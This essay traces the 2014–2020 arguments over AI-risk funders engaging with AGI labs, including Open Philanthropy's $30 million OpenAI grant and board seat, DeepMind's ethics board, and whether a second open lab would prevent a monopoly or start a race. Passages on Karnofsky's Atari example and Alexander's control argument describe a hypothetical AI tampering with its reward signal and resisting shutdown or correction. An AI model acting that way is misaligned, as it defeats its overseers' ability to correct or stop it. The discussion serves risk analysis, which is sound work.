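# Influence or legitimacy: the 2014–2020 arguments over engaging AGI labs

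## Who was trying to influence which AI labs between 2014 and 2020?

Between 2014 and 2020, a loose circle of philanthropists, researchers and writers who feared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tried to influence the labs building it. Some bought shares in the labs, gave them money, joined their boards or went to work for them. They expected this to give them a say in how carefully the labs worked, and perhaps in how fast. Critics, many of them from the same circle, expected the labs to use the money, recruits and credibility to build dangerous systems sooner.

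Between 2014 and 2020, the main AGI labs were DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco. An AGI lab is one whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work people can do.

### Why people feared advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that became the main funder of work on AI risk. He preferred the broader term "transformative AI" to "AGI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that did the work of scientists in a few important fields might be enough, even if it didn't match people at everything. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and conceded that the estimate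 rested on many undocumented conversations.

Karnofsky's companion post of the same month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, separated misuse, where a dictator or terrorist turns a powerful system on others, from accidents, where nobody intends any harm. His example of an accident began with a program DeepMind had built to play Atari video games. The program received the game score as a "reward" and learned which controller moves raised it. This works well within a game, because a high score is more or less what the programmers want. But a much more capable learner acting in the real world could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, set it to the maximum, and then stop people from shutting it down or repairing it. This would correctly solve the problem as the programmers had written it. Testing might not reveal the fault, because the system could behave well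 until it had enough ability and data to find this solution.

Alignment research, which many documents of the time call "AI safety", aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more powerful. The two can overlap. Dewey (2017), who was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the subject, gave a talk called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* in which he praised a joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers. They had people rate a system's behaviour and used the ratings to steer its learning. Dewey reasonably counted this as alignment research, but a system that learns what people want is also a more useful product. People who agreed that labs should do more alignment research could therefore still disagree about whether a given project made anyone safer.

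They also disagreed about the size of the problem. Dewey had met some researchers who thought ordinary engineering would solve alignment along the way, and others who saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach. Most AI researchers he talked to held views somewhere in between.

Two further ideas made the behaviour of individual labs seem important. One was the race, in which developers cut safety work because they fear a rival will finish first. A lab cannot spend the same time and money on both making a system safer and getting ahead. How much safety work sets the leading developer back depends on its lead over the next. With a two-year lead, a lab can spend a year on testing and still finish first, which it could not do if it were only two weeks ahead.

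The other idea was the hard takeoff (or fast takeoff), a jump from modest to far superhuman AI too fast for people to correct mistakes. The supposed cause is self-improvement, in which a system good at designing AI designs a better version of itself, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his fortune with Skype, called this the main realisation that had drawn him into the subject, and still thought such an accident in a lab was possible. By then he also gave some weight to a slower story, in which AI systems reach or pass human level without understanding their own workings well enough to improve themselves suddenly. A position inside any single lab matters less if progress is gradual, because governments, rivals and the public have time to react, than in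 a hard takeoff, where almost everything depends on the people inside one lab at the time.

The main funder did not oppose AI. Karnofsky expected it to do good on balance, thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely given the precautions he expected people to take, and believed that government regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive. These views gave him little reason to campaign against the labs and some reason to get to know them.

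### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying the company; the news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), gave the reported price as $400 million to $500 million. Two of the people most worried about AI had already invested: Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also sat on the board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Replying online to the claim *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had missed the first investment round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1%.

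OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founders said that because it did not need to make money for shareholders, it could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) reported that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

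Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up, was the third candidate. The Washington Times (2014) reported that it hoped to reproduce the brain's capacity for vision, movement, language and mathematics, and eventually build a computer that thinks like a person. By January 2015 it had raised $70 million from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and others, according to Fortune (2015). It published little about its work. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs it most wanted to be close to, and added that Vicarious might belong with them but that it knew too little to be confident. The later dispute was almost entirely about OpenAI and DeepMind.

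### The outsiders

Open Philanthropy had the most money. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and has used the name Coefficient Giving since November 2025. In 2017, Dewey described its plan for AI risk as building up a research field, and it gave grants to university professors and their students for that purpose. Its engagement with a lab was in addition to these grants.

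The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was the oldest of the groups. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, originally to create a "friendly" self-improving AI. By the 2010s it worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment. Its budget was far smaller than the labs'. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. Musk read it, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* quoted his August 2014 warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

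80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort help most. It matters here because its readers included the young researchers a lab might hire. When Tallinn was asked in 2018 what people who wanted to help should do, he said they should follow 80,000 Hours' advice.

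Much of the arguing took place on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The writers there held no position in any lab and most had no money to give, but they could criticise quickly. Hoffman (2017) attacked Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI within weeks of its announcement in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, posted on both LessWrong and his own blog. By his count, the grant exceeded all the funder's other AI safety giving combined.

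The outsiders and the labs overlapped. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while working as researchers at OpenAI. Tallinn gave money to both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, as Fortune (2020) noted, and Musk funded the institute while co-chairing OpenAI. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. But he also found that people at risk-focused organisations had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. A group in that position had few ways to learn what the labs were doing except through friends.

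### The forms engagement took

Engagement means funding, investing in, advising, joining or governing a lab in the hope of changing what it does. Public endorsement also counts, because it too linked outsiders' names to a lab.

- Investment: in March 2014 Musk took part in a $40 million round for Vicarious. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quoted his explanation that he was not after a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on".
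- Grant: in March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI.
- Board seat: Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the same arrangement. By February 2018 he was one of four directors, with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to OpenAI (2018).
- Employment: Amodei and Christiano were on OpenAI's research staff by March 2017.
- Advice: in February 2018 OpenAI named Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host on the subject of clear thinking, as an adviser.
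- Public endorsement: on the day of OpenAI's launch, MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) welcomed the new lab and looked forward to working with it.

Shares, board seats, jobs and endorsements give very different amounts of power over a lab. A holder of 1% of the shares can ask questions but has little voting power. A director has a vote and sees confidential plans. An employee may have no vote but still decide how experiments are designed. An endorsement gives no power over the lab, but it adds to the lab's legitimacy, which is the standing that a lab or research field gains when respected outsiders support it. A lab can also add to the legitimacy of a field, and Open Philanthropy hoped that work on AI risk would gain respect from its association with a leading lab.

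Influence is harder to establish than any of these. It means a change in a lab's conduct that would not have happened without the engagement, so establishing it requires estimating what the lab would have done otherwise. For example, a lab that hires alignment researchers after taking a grant may have planned to hire them anyway.

### Main events and texts, 2014–2020

The entries from late 2018 onwards follow Timelines Wiki.

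| Date | Event or text |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google confirms its purchase of DeepMind |
| March 2014 | Musk joins an investment round in Vicarious |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority for Open Philanthropy |
| June 2016 | Amodei and others publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical alignment problems |
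| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its grant to OpenAI and Karnofsky's board seat |
| April 2017 | Hoffman publishes his criticism of the grant |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy awards MIRI $3.75 million |
| February 2018 | OpenAI announces that Musk will leave its board |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles |
| Late 2018 | MIRI announces that it will keep its research private by default |
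| 2019 | OpenAI unveils GPT-2, a text-generating model, and at first withholds the full version |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, its successor |
| Late 2020 or early 2021 | Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI; they go on to found Anthropic, a rival lab |

### How to read the record

The arguments deserve different weight because some were public when people made them, some were private and came out years later, and some are recollections.

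Texts published at the time are the best evidence of what people argued openly and what their opponents had a chance to answer, but they are weaker evidence of what people believed. OpenAI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before publication, and Open Philanthropy wrote in it that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". In a November 2021 correction to MIRI's welcome, the writer remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015 but writing only from the optimism.

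Public texts can also change after publication. The launch statement on OpenAI's website now expresses a wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), dated the day of the launch, instead has "as is possible safely", as does the passage MIRI quoted that day. These two independent copies are enough to establish that the 2015 statement included the word "safely", which matters for judging what the founders promised.

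Private messages are often franker than public statements. The main examples are emails among OpenAI's founders that became public in 2024 during Musk's lawsuit against the company. They show what someone told a colleague on a given date. But the parties to a lawsuit choose what to release to help them win, so the selection may mislead even if every message is genuine. Also, an argument made only in private emails could not have warned or persuaded anyone who didn't receive them.

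Recollections are the least reliable sources, because later events distort memory. Semafor reported in 2023 that Tallinn had offered to support OpenAI's safety research but never put money into the lab. Yet OpenAI had listed him among its new donors in February 2018. He may have pledged money without paying it, or the reporter may have meant investments rather than gifts. The 2018 list is better evidence that OpenAI publicly claimed his support, but it does not prove that any money arrived.

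Recollections may be almost the only evidence of what happened inside a boardroom. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter was unsure what could legally be made public and thought it "pretty tough" to establish counterfactual influence on any board.

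## What was the case for taking a stake or a board seat in a lab?

A shareholder or director can learn what a lab is doing and can sometimes change it. Elon Musk explained his stake in DeepMind mainly as a way to learn what the lab was doing. Open Philanthropy wanted its 2017 grant to OpenAI to help it both learn what the lab was doing and influence it. It published its reasons at some length, so its case is much easier to test than the investors'.

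### Why Musk and Tallinn backed DeepMind

Musk's concern about AI came at least partly from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. In Readly's *The control key* (2023), Hassabis recalled meeting Musk at a conference in 2012 and then visiting his rocket factory. Musk told him that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

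In a CNBC interview in June 2014, which Weiss reported the next day, Musk said he had backed DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on AI. Fortune (2017) quotes another remark he made to CNBC that year: "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad". But when an interviewer asked which dangers he could do something about, he said he didn't know. Google had bought DeepMind five months before the June interview, so the interview is good evidence of how Musk explained the stake afterwards but weaker evidence of what he intended when he bought it.

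Watching a lab helps only if the watcher can act on what they see. An investor who learns something alarming can argue with the founders, warn other people, stay out of the next funding round or start a rival, as Musk eventually did. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the book's account of a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX. Musk attended with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn (not the Hoffman who criticised the 2017 grant). According to the book, the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis by helping to found OpenAI. "Double-cross" reflects Hassabis's side of the story. But if the account is roughly right, the access DeepMind gave its overseers helped to create a competitor, and nothing in the account suggests that they made DeepMind more careful.

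In an interview of about 2015 for the online magazine Edge, the investor Jaan Tallinn argued that everyone on the causal path of a new technology, including the people who fund it, is partly responsible for making it beneficial. In 2023 he told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". According to the notes for *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he also invested to have a seat at the table in organisations that might take on too much risk. Both are later accounts of his motives, but they fit what he told Edge.

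A careful investor's money displaces a careless investor's only when a lab has more offers than it needs. If a lab wants to raise £2 million and has offers of £3 million, a careful investor who gets into the round pushes out a careless one, and the lab ends up no richer. If it has offers of only £1 million, the careful investor's money makes the lab bigger. DeepMind did have backers with other priorities. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, that Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that runaway machine intelligence would take too long to arrive. Tallinn's small stake came from the later rounds, so it can have displaced only a little money, and none if DeepMind would have struggled to fill those rounds without him.

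Tallinn had a board seat as well as shares. He told Edge that he had become "much more calm" about AI, perhaps because he had spent longer around AI companies and knew the people there to be well-meaning. That offers some reassurance to anyone worried that a lab's leaders are reckless or malicious. It's less reassuring about the danger Tallinn described in the same interview, because even well-meaning people could build a very competent system that steers the world towards something they didn't want.

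In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (July 2019), Tallinn vouched for the competence of the safety staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, whom he talked to often, but said it remained to be seen how well the two organisations would integrate the safety staff's work. He thought OpenAI was better placed, because its founders had cared about safety from the start and DeepMind had "tacked this capability on later". A board seat is supposed to help with this kind of institutional problem, but Tallinn, a former director with years of access, was unsure how well the institutions would handle it.

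Tallinn also compared DeepMind with Google Brain, another AI group at Google. He said Google Brain had no safety researchers and that, from what he had heard, its culture discouraged talk of safety. The comparison helps his case only if concerned investors caused the difference, and they may not have. Hassabis was warning Musk about AI in 2012, and a founder with those views might have hired safety staff whoever owned the shares.

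### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders got an ethics board from Google, which no small shareholder could have demanded. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, broke the story in The Information on 26 January 2014, the day of the sale. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* repeated the report that the board was a condition of the deal, but admitted to having no idea what this meant. Nobody else outside the two companies knew either. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether DeepMind had insisted on the board as a basic precaution or as a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also noted that Google had just bought seven robotics companies, one of which had US military contracts.

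Tallinn supplied the best evidence that the promise affected the sale. He told The Guardian, for *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer had not been the highest. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its future work. He also said he did not know the details of the negotiations. He may have left DeepMind's board of directors before they took place. If he was still on it, then a director did not know the details of the talks that settled who would control the company's most dangerous technology.

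The public learned almost nothing about the board. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened it, that its purpose so far was mainly to educate its own members, and that there was nothing major to announce. A year later the company still would not tell The Guardian who sat on it or what they discussed. Nick Bostrom defended the quiet, arguing that a board with a long-term remit should work well rather than quickly, and said he could think of no other small company that had secured such a mechanism from a large buyer. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the board was slow, but it doesn't explain why the names had to be secret. DeepMind had a separate board for its health projects, whose members were publicly named and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement.

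When DeepMind announced a new ethics unit in October 2017, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the unit was not the promised board, whose membership was still unknown. The date of the board's first meeting is also uncertain. Silicon Republic gave early 2016, but the meeting, held at SpaceX, must have happened before OpenAI launched in December 2015.

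Hodson gave the fullest description of what the founders had obtained. An anonymous source told him that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. The agreement would give the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

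If those sources were right, this arrangement was much stronger than an advisory committee because it gave the board legal control. But that control applied only once AGI existed, and somebody would have to decide when a system counted as AGI. In Hodson's account, the board had no stated say over how fast or how carefully DeepMind worked toward AGI. The founders would also help judge their own invention.

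Hodson thought Hassabis also had informal power, because his researchers were loyal to him and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. The founders' bargaining power came from owning something that several large companies wanted. An outsider with 1% of the shares or one board seat has no comparable bargaining power, so the ethics board is poor evidence for what such an outsider could achieve.

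### What Open Philanthropy arranged with OpenAI

OpenAI was a nonprofit, so an outsider couldn't buy shares in it. OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed something broader. It would give $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He also planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings.

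The money was "general support", which OpenAI could spend on anything, and at the time most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. Karnofsky expected to press for whatever promising alignment research there was to do, close analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to introduce OpenAI to groups that concentrated on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

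The announcement from its partner foundation, Good Ventures, repeats the central claim that most of the benefit would come from the partnership and less from funding OpenAI's research. Dewey made the same point later that year, arguing that the grant wasn't just money for OpenAI to do what it had already planned. The grant should therefore be judged by what the relationship changed.

### Do the premises hold up?

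Open Philanthropy didn't set its argument out as a proof, but it comes to this:

1. A small number of labs will matter most to how transformative AI turns out.
2. Research on AI safety needs a home inside those labs.
3. A close partner of such a lab gains influence over it, knowledge of the field and contacts among top researchers.
4. If transformative AI comes within 20 years, OpenAI is fairly likely to be extraordinarily important.
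5. A small chance of a very large benefit can justify a large grant.

Open Philanthropy looked for organisations outside academia and government that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely based on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. DeepMind was an obvious choice because its program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016, a decade sooner than experts had predicted. OpenAI was fifteen months old and had much less to show, so choosing it was riskier. The choice seems reasonable in light of GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020, the year the grant's term ended.

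The word "explicitly" causes some trouble, because a lab can advance dangerous technology without announcing AGI as its goal. Tallinn told Palladium that Google Brain was already using AI systems to design other AI systems. Google Brain was also reportedly averse to talk of safety, and nobody was offering a worried philanthropist a seat there. Outsiders could most easily get seats at labs whose leaders already shared their fears, where a seat was likely to make the least difference.

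Open Philanthropy thought that industry might become more important than academia as AI advanced. A respected lab that employed safety researchers would give them somewhere to build a career and make their subject look legitimate. Dewey added that much safety research requires fairly capable systems to experiment on.

This is a persuasive reason to want safety teams in labs but a weaker one for making this grant, because such teams could form in other ways. Dewey praised a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that, he said, Open Philanthropy was neither funding nor playing a direct role in. He also believed that academic machine learning already had people with the right skills, and he considered the grants to professors and their students among the best ways to produce experts quickly, even if AI arrived soon. So Open Philanthropy could pursue the same end without paying for a lab's general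 research.

Open Philanthropy's grant was much more likely to bring knowledge and contacts than influence. Someone who attends a lab's meetings every week will almost certainly learn how it works and get to know its researchers, which could improve every other grant Open Philanthropy made in the field. But a director can't publish what he hears in confidence, so the knowledge helps the funder far more than it helps others who are worried about AI.

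Karnofsky's influence is much less certain. The other directors could outvote him, so he had to rely mainly on persuasion. He could threaten not to renew the grant, but the threat was weak because OpenAI had significant money from elsewhere, which was partly why Open Philanthropy was comfortable giving such a large sum.

Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as highly "value-aligned" with it and knew of no remaining clear disagreement. This complicated the case for a board seat, because a director who agrees with his colleagues doesn't change their decisions. Open Philanthropy answered that the two organisations had started from different assumptions and might well disagree in future. On this reading, the seat was a kind of insurance. Its value would depend on how Karnofsky fared in a serious dispute, which nobody could know in 2017.

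The one past disagreement with OpenAI that Open Philanthropy described doesn't help the case for a board seat. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be a mistake, because a lab might need to keep a major breakthrough secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material more in keeping with that concern. As Dewey understood it, OpenAI saw openness as a good starting point but wouldn't release something it expected to have horrible consequences. OpenAI had therefore shifted on a central question before Karnofsky joined the board. Informal conversations may have helped, since the two organisations already had friends in common, and those conversations didn't require a $30 million grant.

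Dewey tested projects by asking whether they would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. He explained that Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if transformative AI came early, when few people would have spent their careers preparing for it. If it came late, there would be a mature field of experts, and one more funder would matter less. Open Philanthropy didn't claim that transformative AI was likely to come soon.

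This is a sensible way to choose among projects, and a critic who merely thinks AI is far off hasn't refuted it. The step from "AI comes early" to "OpenAI matters enormously" is weaker. Twenty years is a long time for an organisation that was fifteen months old, and the grant lasted only three years. A seat held in 2017 helps in 2030 only if Karnofsky or a like-minded successor still holds it, or if he has changed something that lasts, such as a rule or a team. Open Philanthropy replied, in effect, that nobody can plan ten years ahead and that a close relationship would leave it better able to react to whatever happened, but the relationship would help only if it lasted.

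Open Philanthropy was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". Most people accept this reasoning when they buy fire insurance, and it would be odd to reject it for a catastrophe that could affect everyone. But the same reasoning applies to small chances of great harm, so a funder willing to fund a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing disaster should also worry about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one.

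The most obvious way the grant could do harm was by speeding up capabilities research. Open Philanthropy's published case has no section on this. Its staff may well have discussed it, since they wrote that they couldn't communicate their full thinking about the size of the grant. When an audience member asked Dewey whether anyone could or should slow AI down, he guessed that so much money and pressure was pushing AI forward that Open Philanthropy had no good way to change its speed. He also doubted that capabilities and safety were separate technologies in a race with each other, because safety researchers need capable systems to study.

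Dewey's first reply partly defends the grant, because a funder too small to slow the field probably can't speed it up much either. But a grant can strengthen one lab without noticeably changing the total amount of AI research. Dewey thought that racing could greatly increase the risk of accidents, so a stronger contender might matter even if the field moved no faster. His other reply shows that some capabilities research helps safety, but not that the extra research funded by a general grant is of that kind.

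### How much harm would cancel the benefit?

A worked example shows how much depends on the harm being small. The numbers are invented, although the 10% is close to Open Philanthropy's estimate.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI comes early and that OpenAI is then decisive. Suppose also that, in those worlds, the board seat lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that it makes no difference in any other world. The overall gain is

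10% × 1 percentage point = 0.1 percentage point.

If the grant also added 0.1 percentage point of risk in every possible future, perhaps by strengthening a lab that turns out to be careless, that would cancel the gain exactly. Suppose AI comes early in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and the seat prevents one catastrophe among those 100. One extra catastrophe caused by the grant anywhere among the 1,000 would offset that benefit.

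The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

| Chance of early AI with OpenAI decisive | Cut in risk if the seat works | Chance that the seat works | Added risk, across all worlds, that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | certain | 0.1 point |
| 20% | 1 point | certain | 0.2 point |
| 10% | 1 point | 1 in 5 | 0.02 point |

The grant could also do harm by bringing AI forward. Suppose catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely if AI comes early, because people have had less time to prepare. If the grant raises the chance of early AI from 10% to 10.5%, it adds 0.5% × 20 points of risk, which is again 0.1 point and roughly cancels the benefit. Half a percentage point would be a large effect for one grant on a whole industry, and a supporter could reasonably say that the true figure was far smaller. But the supporter would then have to explain why the same grant could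 have a large effect on safety. The best explanation, and I think the strongest defence of the grant, is that Karnofsky would spend his time on safety and governance, where few people were working, while the money would add little to the much larger sum going into capabilities research. Open Philanthropy did not spell this out.

The $30 million could also have gone elsewhere. It was eight times the three-year grant that MIRI received that October. If another use of the money would have cut the overall risk by 0.05 point with no danger of increasing it, the partnership in the first row of the table is the better choice only if it does less than 0.05 point of harm. Open Philanthropy had a partial reply, since it was reluctant to supply too much of any one organisation's budget and smaller groups would soon have reached that limit.

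### How Open Philanthropy planned to judge the result

Nobody can observe a change of 0.1 percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that happens once or never. Open Philanthropy therefore had to rely on signs it could see. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, and it listed three questions:

- Has the partnership led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
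- Is OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups, in talent and in its likelihood of progress towards transformative AI?
- How closely does Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the main issues of AI risk?

The right test of influence was whether the grant led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, judged against an estimate of what it would have done without the grant. Changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking are a weaker test, because they could mean either that the funder had learned something important or that it had simply adopted the lab's point of view after three years of weekly visits. Asking whether the two sides came to agree has the same fault, because either could have moved toward the other.

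The question about OpenAI's position makes sense if the aim is to be close to whichever lab matters most. It also means rapid progress in capabilities would count in favour of continuing. None of the three questions was about whether the grant had contributed to that progress.

In deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one. It could therefore justify another grant even if OpenAI was doing badly, as long as the lab seemed to be improving under Karnofsky's influence. Open Philanthropy did not say in advance what OpenAI would have to do for Karnofsky to give up the seat.

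## Would a second safety-minded lab prevent a monopoly or start a race?

When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, people who feared AI had been arguing for more than a year about whether the lab should exist. DeepMind was ahead, and its founders took the danger seriously. OpenAI's founders thought the world needed a second lab anyway, so that Google would not be the only owner of the most powerful AI. Their critics expected a second lab to make both hurry.

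The critics had two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first was that OpenAI planned to publish its research, which careless people could then use. The second was that OpenAI was a new rival to DeepMind, which it would have been even if it had published nothing.

### The founders' case

In the launch statement that Conn reproduced, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Musk and Altman explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted much of the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his site Slate Star Codex.

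Musk told Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having only a few. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said everyone would be able to use them "instead of useable by, say, just Google". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to restrain a bad actor's AI in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

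OpenAI's nonprofit status made the plan believable. A company's shareholders will object if it gives away its best research, because that gives up its advantage over competitors, but a nonprofit has no shareholders.

The argument holds only if several AIs are about equally strong and belong to different people, most of these owners mean well, and all of them can control their AIs. Alignment researchers doubted the condition about control most.

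*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation of the emails released during the lawsuit, shows that the founders had started from a different argument in private. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "someone other than Google" should do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf.

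A month later Altman proposed that the project create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation later paid for Open Philanthropy's grant. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The emails don't show whether anyone asked the other three.

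Putting five well-meaning people in charge of the first AGI is very different from having many AIs keep one another in check. Altman called the distributed future the safest one, so he may have seen the five as a temporary step towards it. But the plan required his group to build AGI first and then share it, and it offered no protection if they changed their minds.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were discussing who would use a superhuman AI without first asking whether anyone could control it. He wrote that if Dr. Evil really managed to use one, we should "cry tears of joy", because it would mean that somebody had solved the problem of controlling it.

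He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Building an AI without testing it is quicker than building one and testing it for years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
2. The race need not be fair. If the best researchers understand the stakes, they will join Dr. Good, and her team will be far enough ahead to spend time on testing.
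3. Suppose Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and holds off from building a superintelligence until it has done the safety work, but publishes the principles.
4. Dr. Amoral downloads them and builds the AI at once. Dr. Good's better team has gained her nothing.

Full publication therefore lets the most careless person in the world set the pace for everyone. Alexander compared it to a group in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but anyone who makes the bomb slightly wrong will destroy a hemisphere.

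Alexander said his conclusion depended on two assumptions, one of which was a hard takeoff. His example was an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved a major open conjecture in mathematics and begun building a ring around the sun. He offered evolution as evidence that this could happen. It took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Perhaps, he suggested, the hard part is reaching cow level, and further progress is mainly a matter of adding simulated neurons.

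The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people had much the same brains when they invented spears as when they invented reactors. Most of the difference came from knowledge they had accumulated and passed on. The speed of human history therefore isn't good evidence that a slightly bigger brain makes an enormous difference, though an AI might absorb that knowledge very quickly, in which case the conclusion would still hold.

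His other assumption was that control is difficult. Google Maps had directed drivers off cliffs, even though its job is simple and tens of millions of people test it every day. Google can fix such errors, but a system more capable than its makers might resist correction, just as we would resist aliens who claimed to have designed us and wanted to correct a mistake in our values. Its makers would have to get it right while it was still weak, and publication would take away the time to do so.

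| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual progress** | Openness stops one owner from gaining too much power | Alexander expected people to have time to adjust their AIs until they cooperated |
| **Hard takeoff** | Dr. Evil is a real danger, so nobody should give him the research | The least careful developer may kill everyone |

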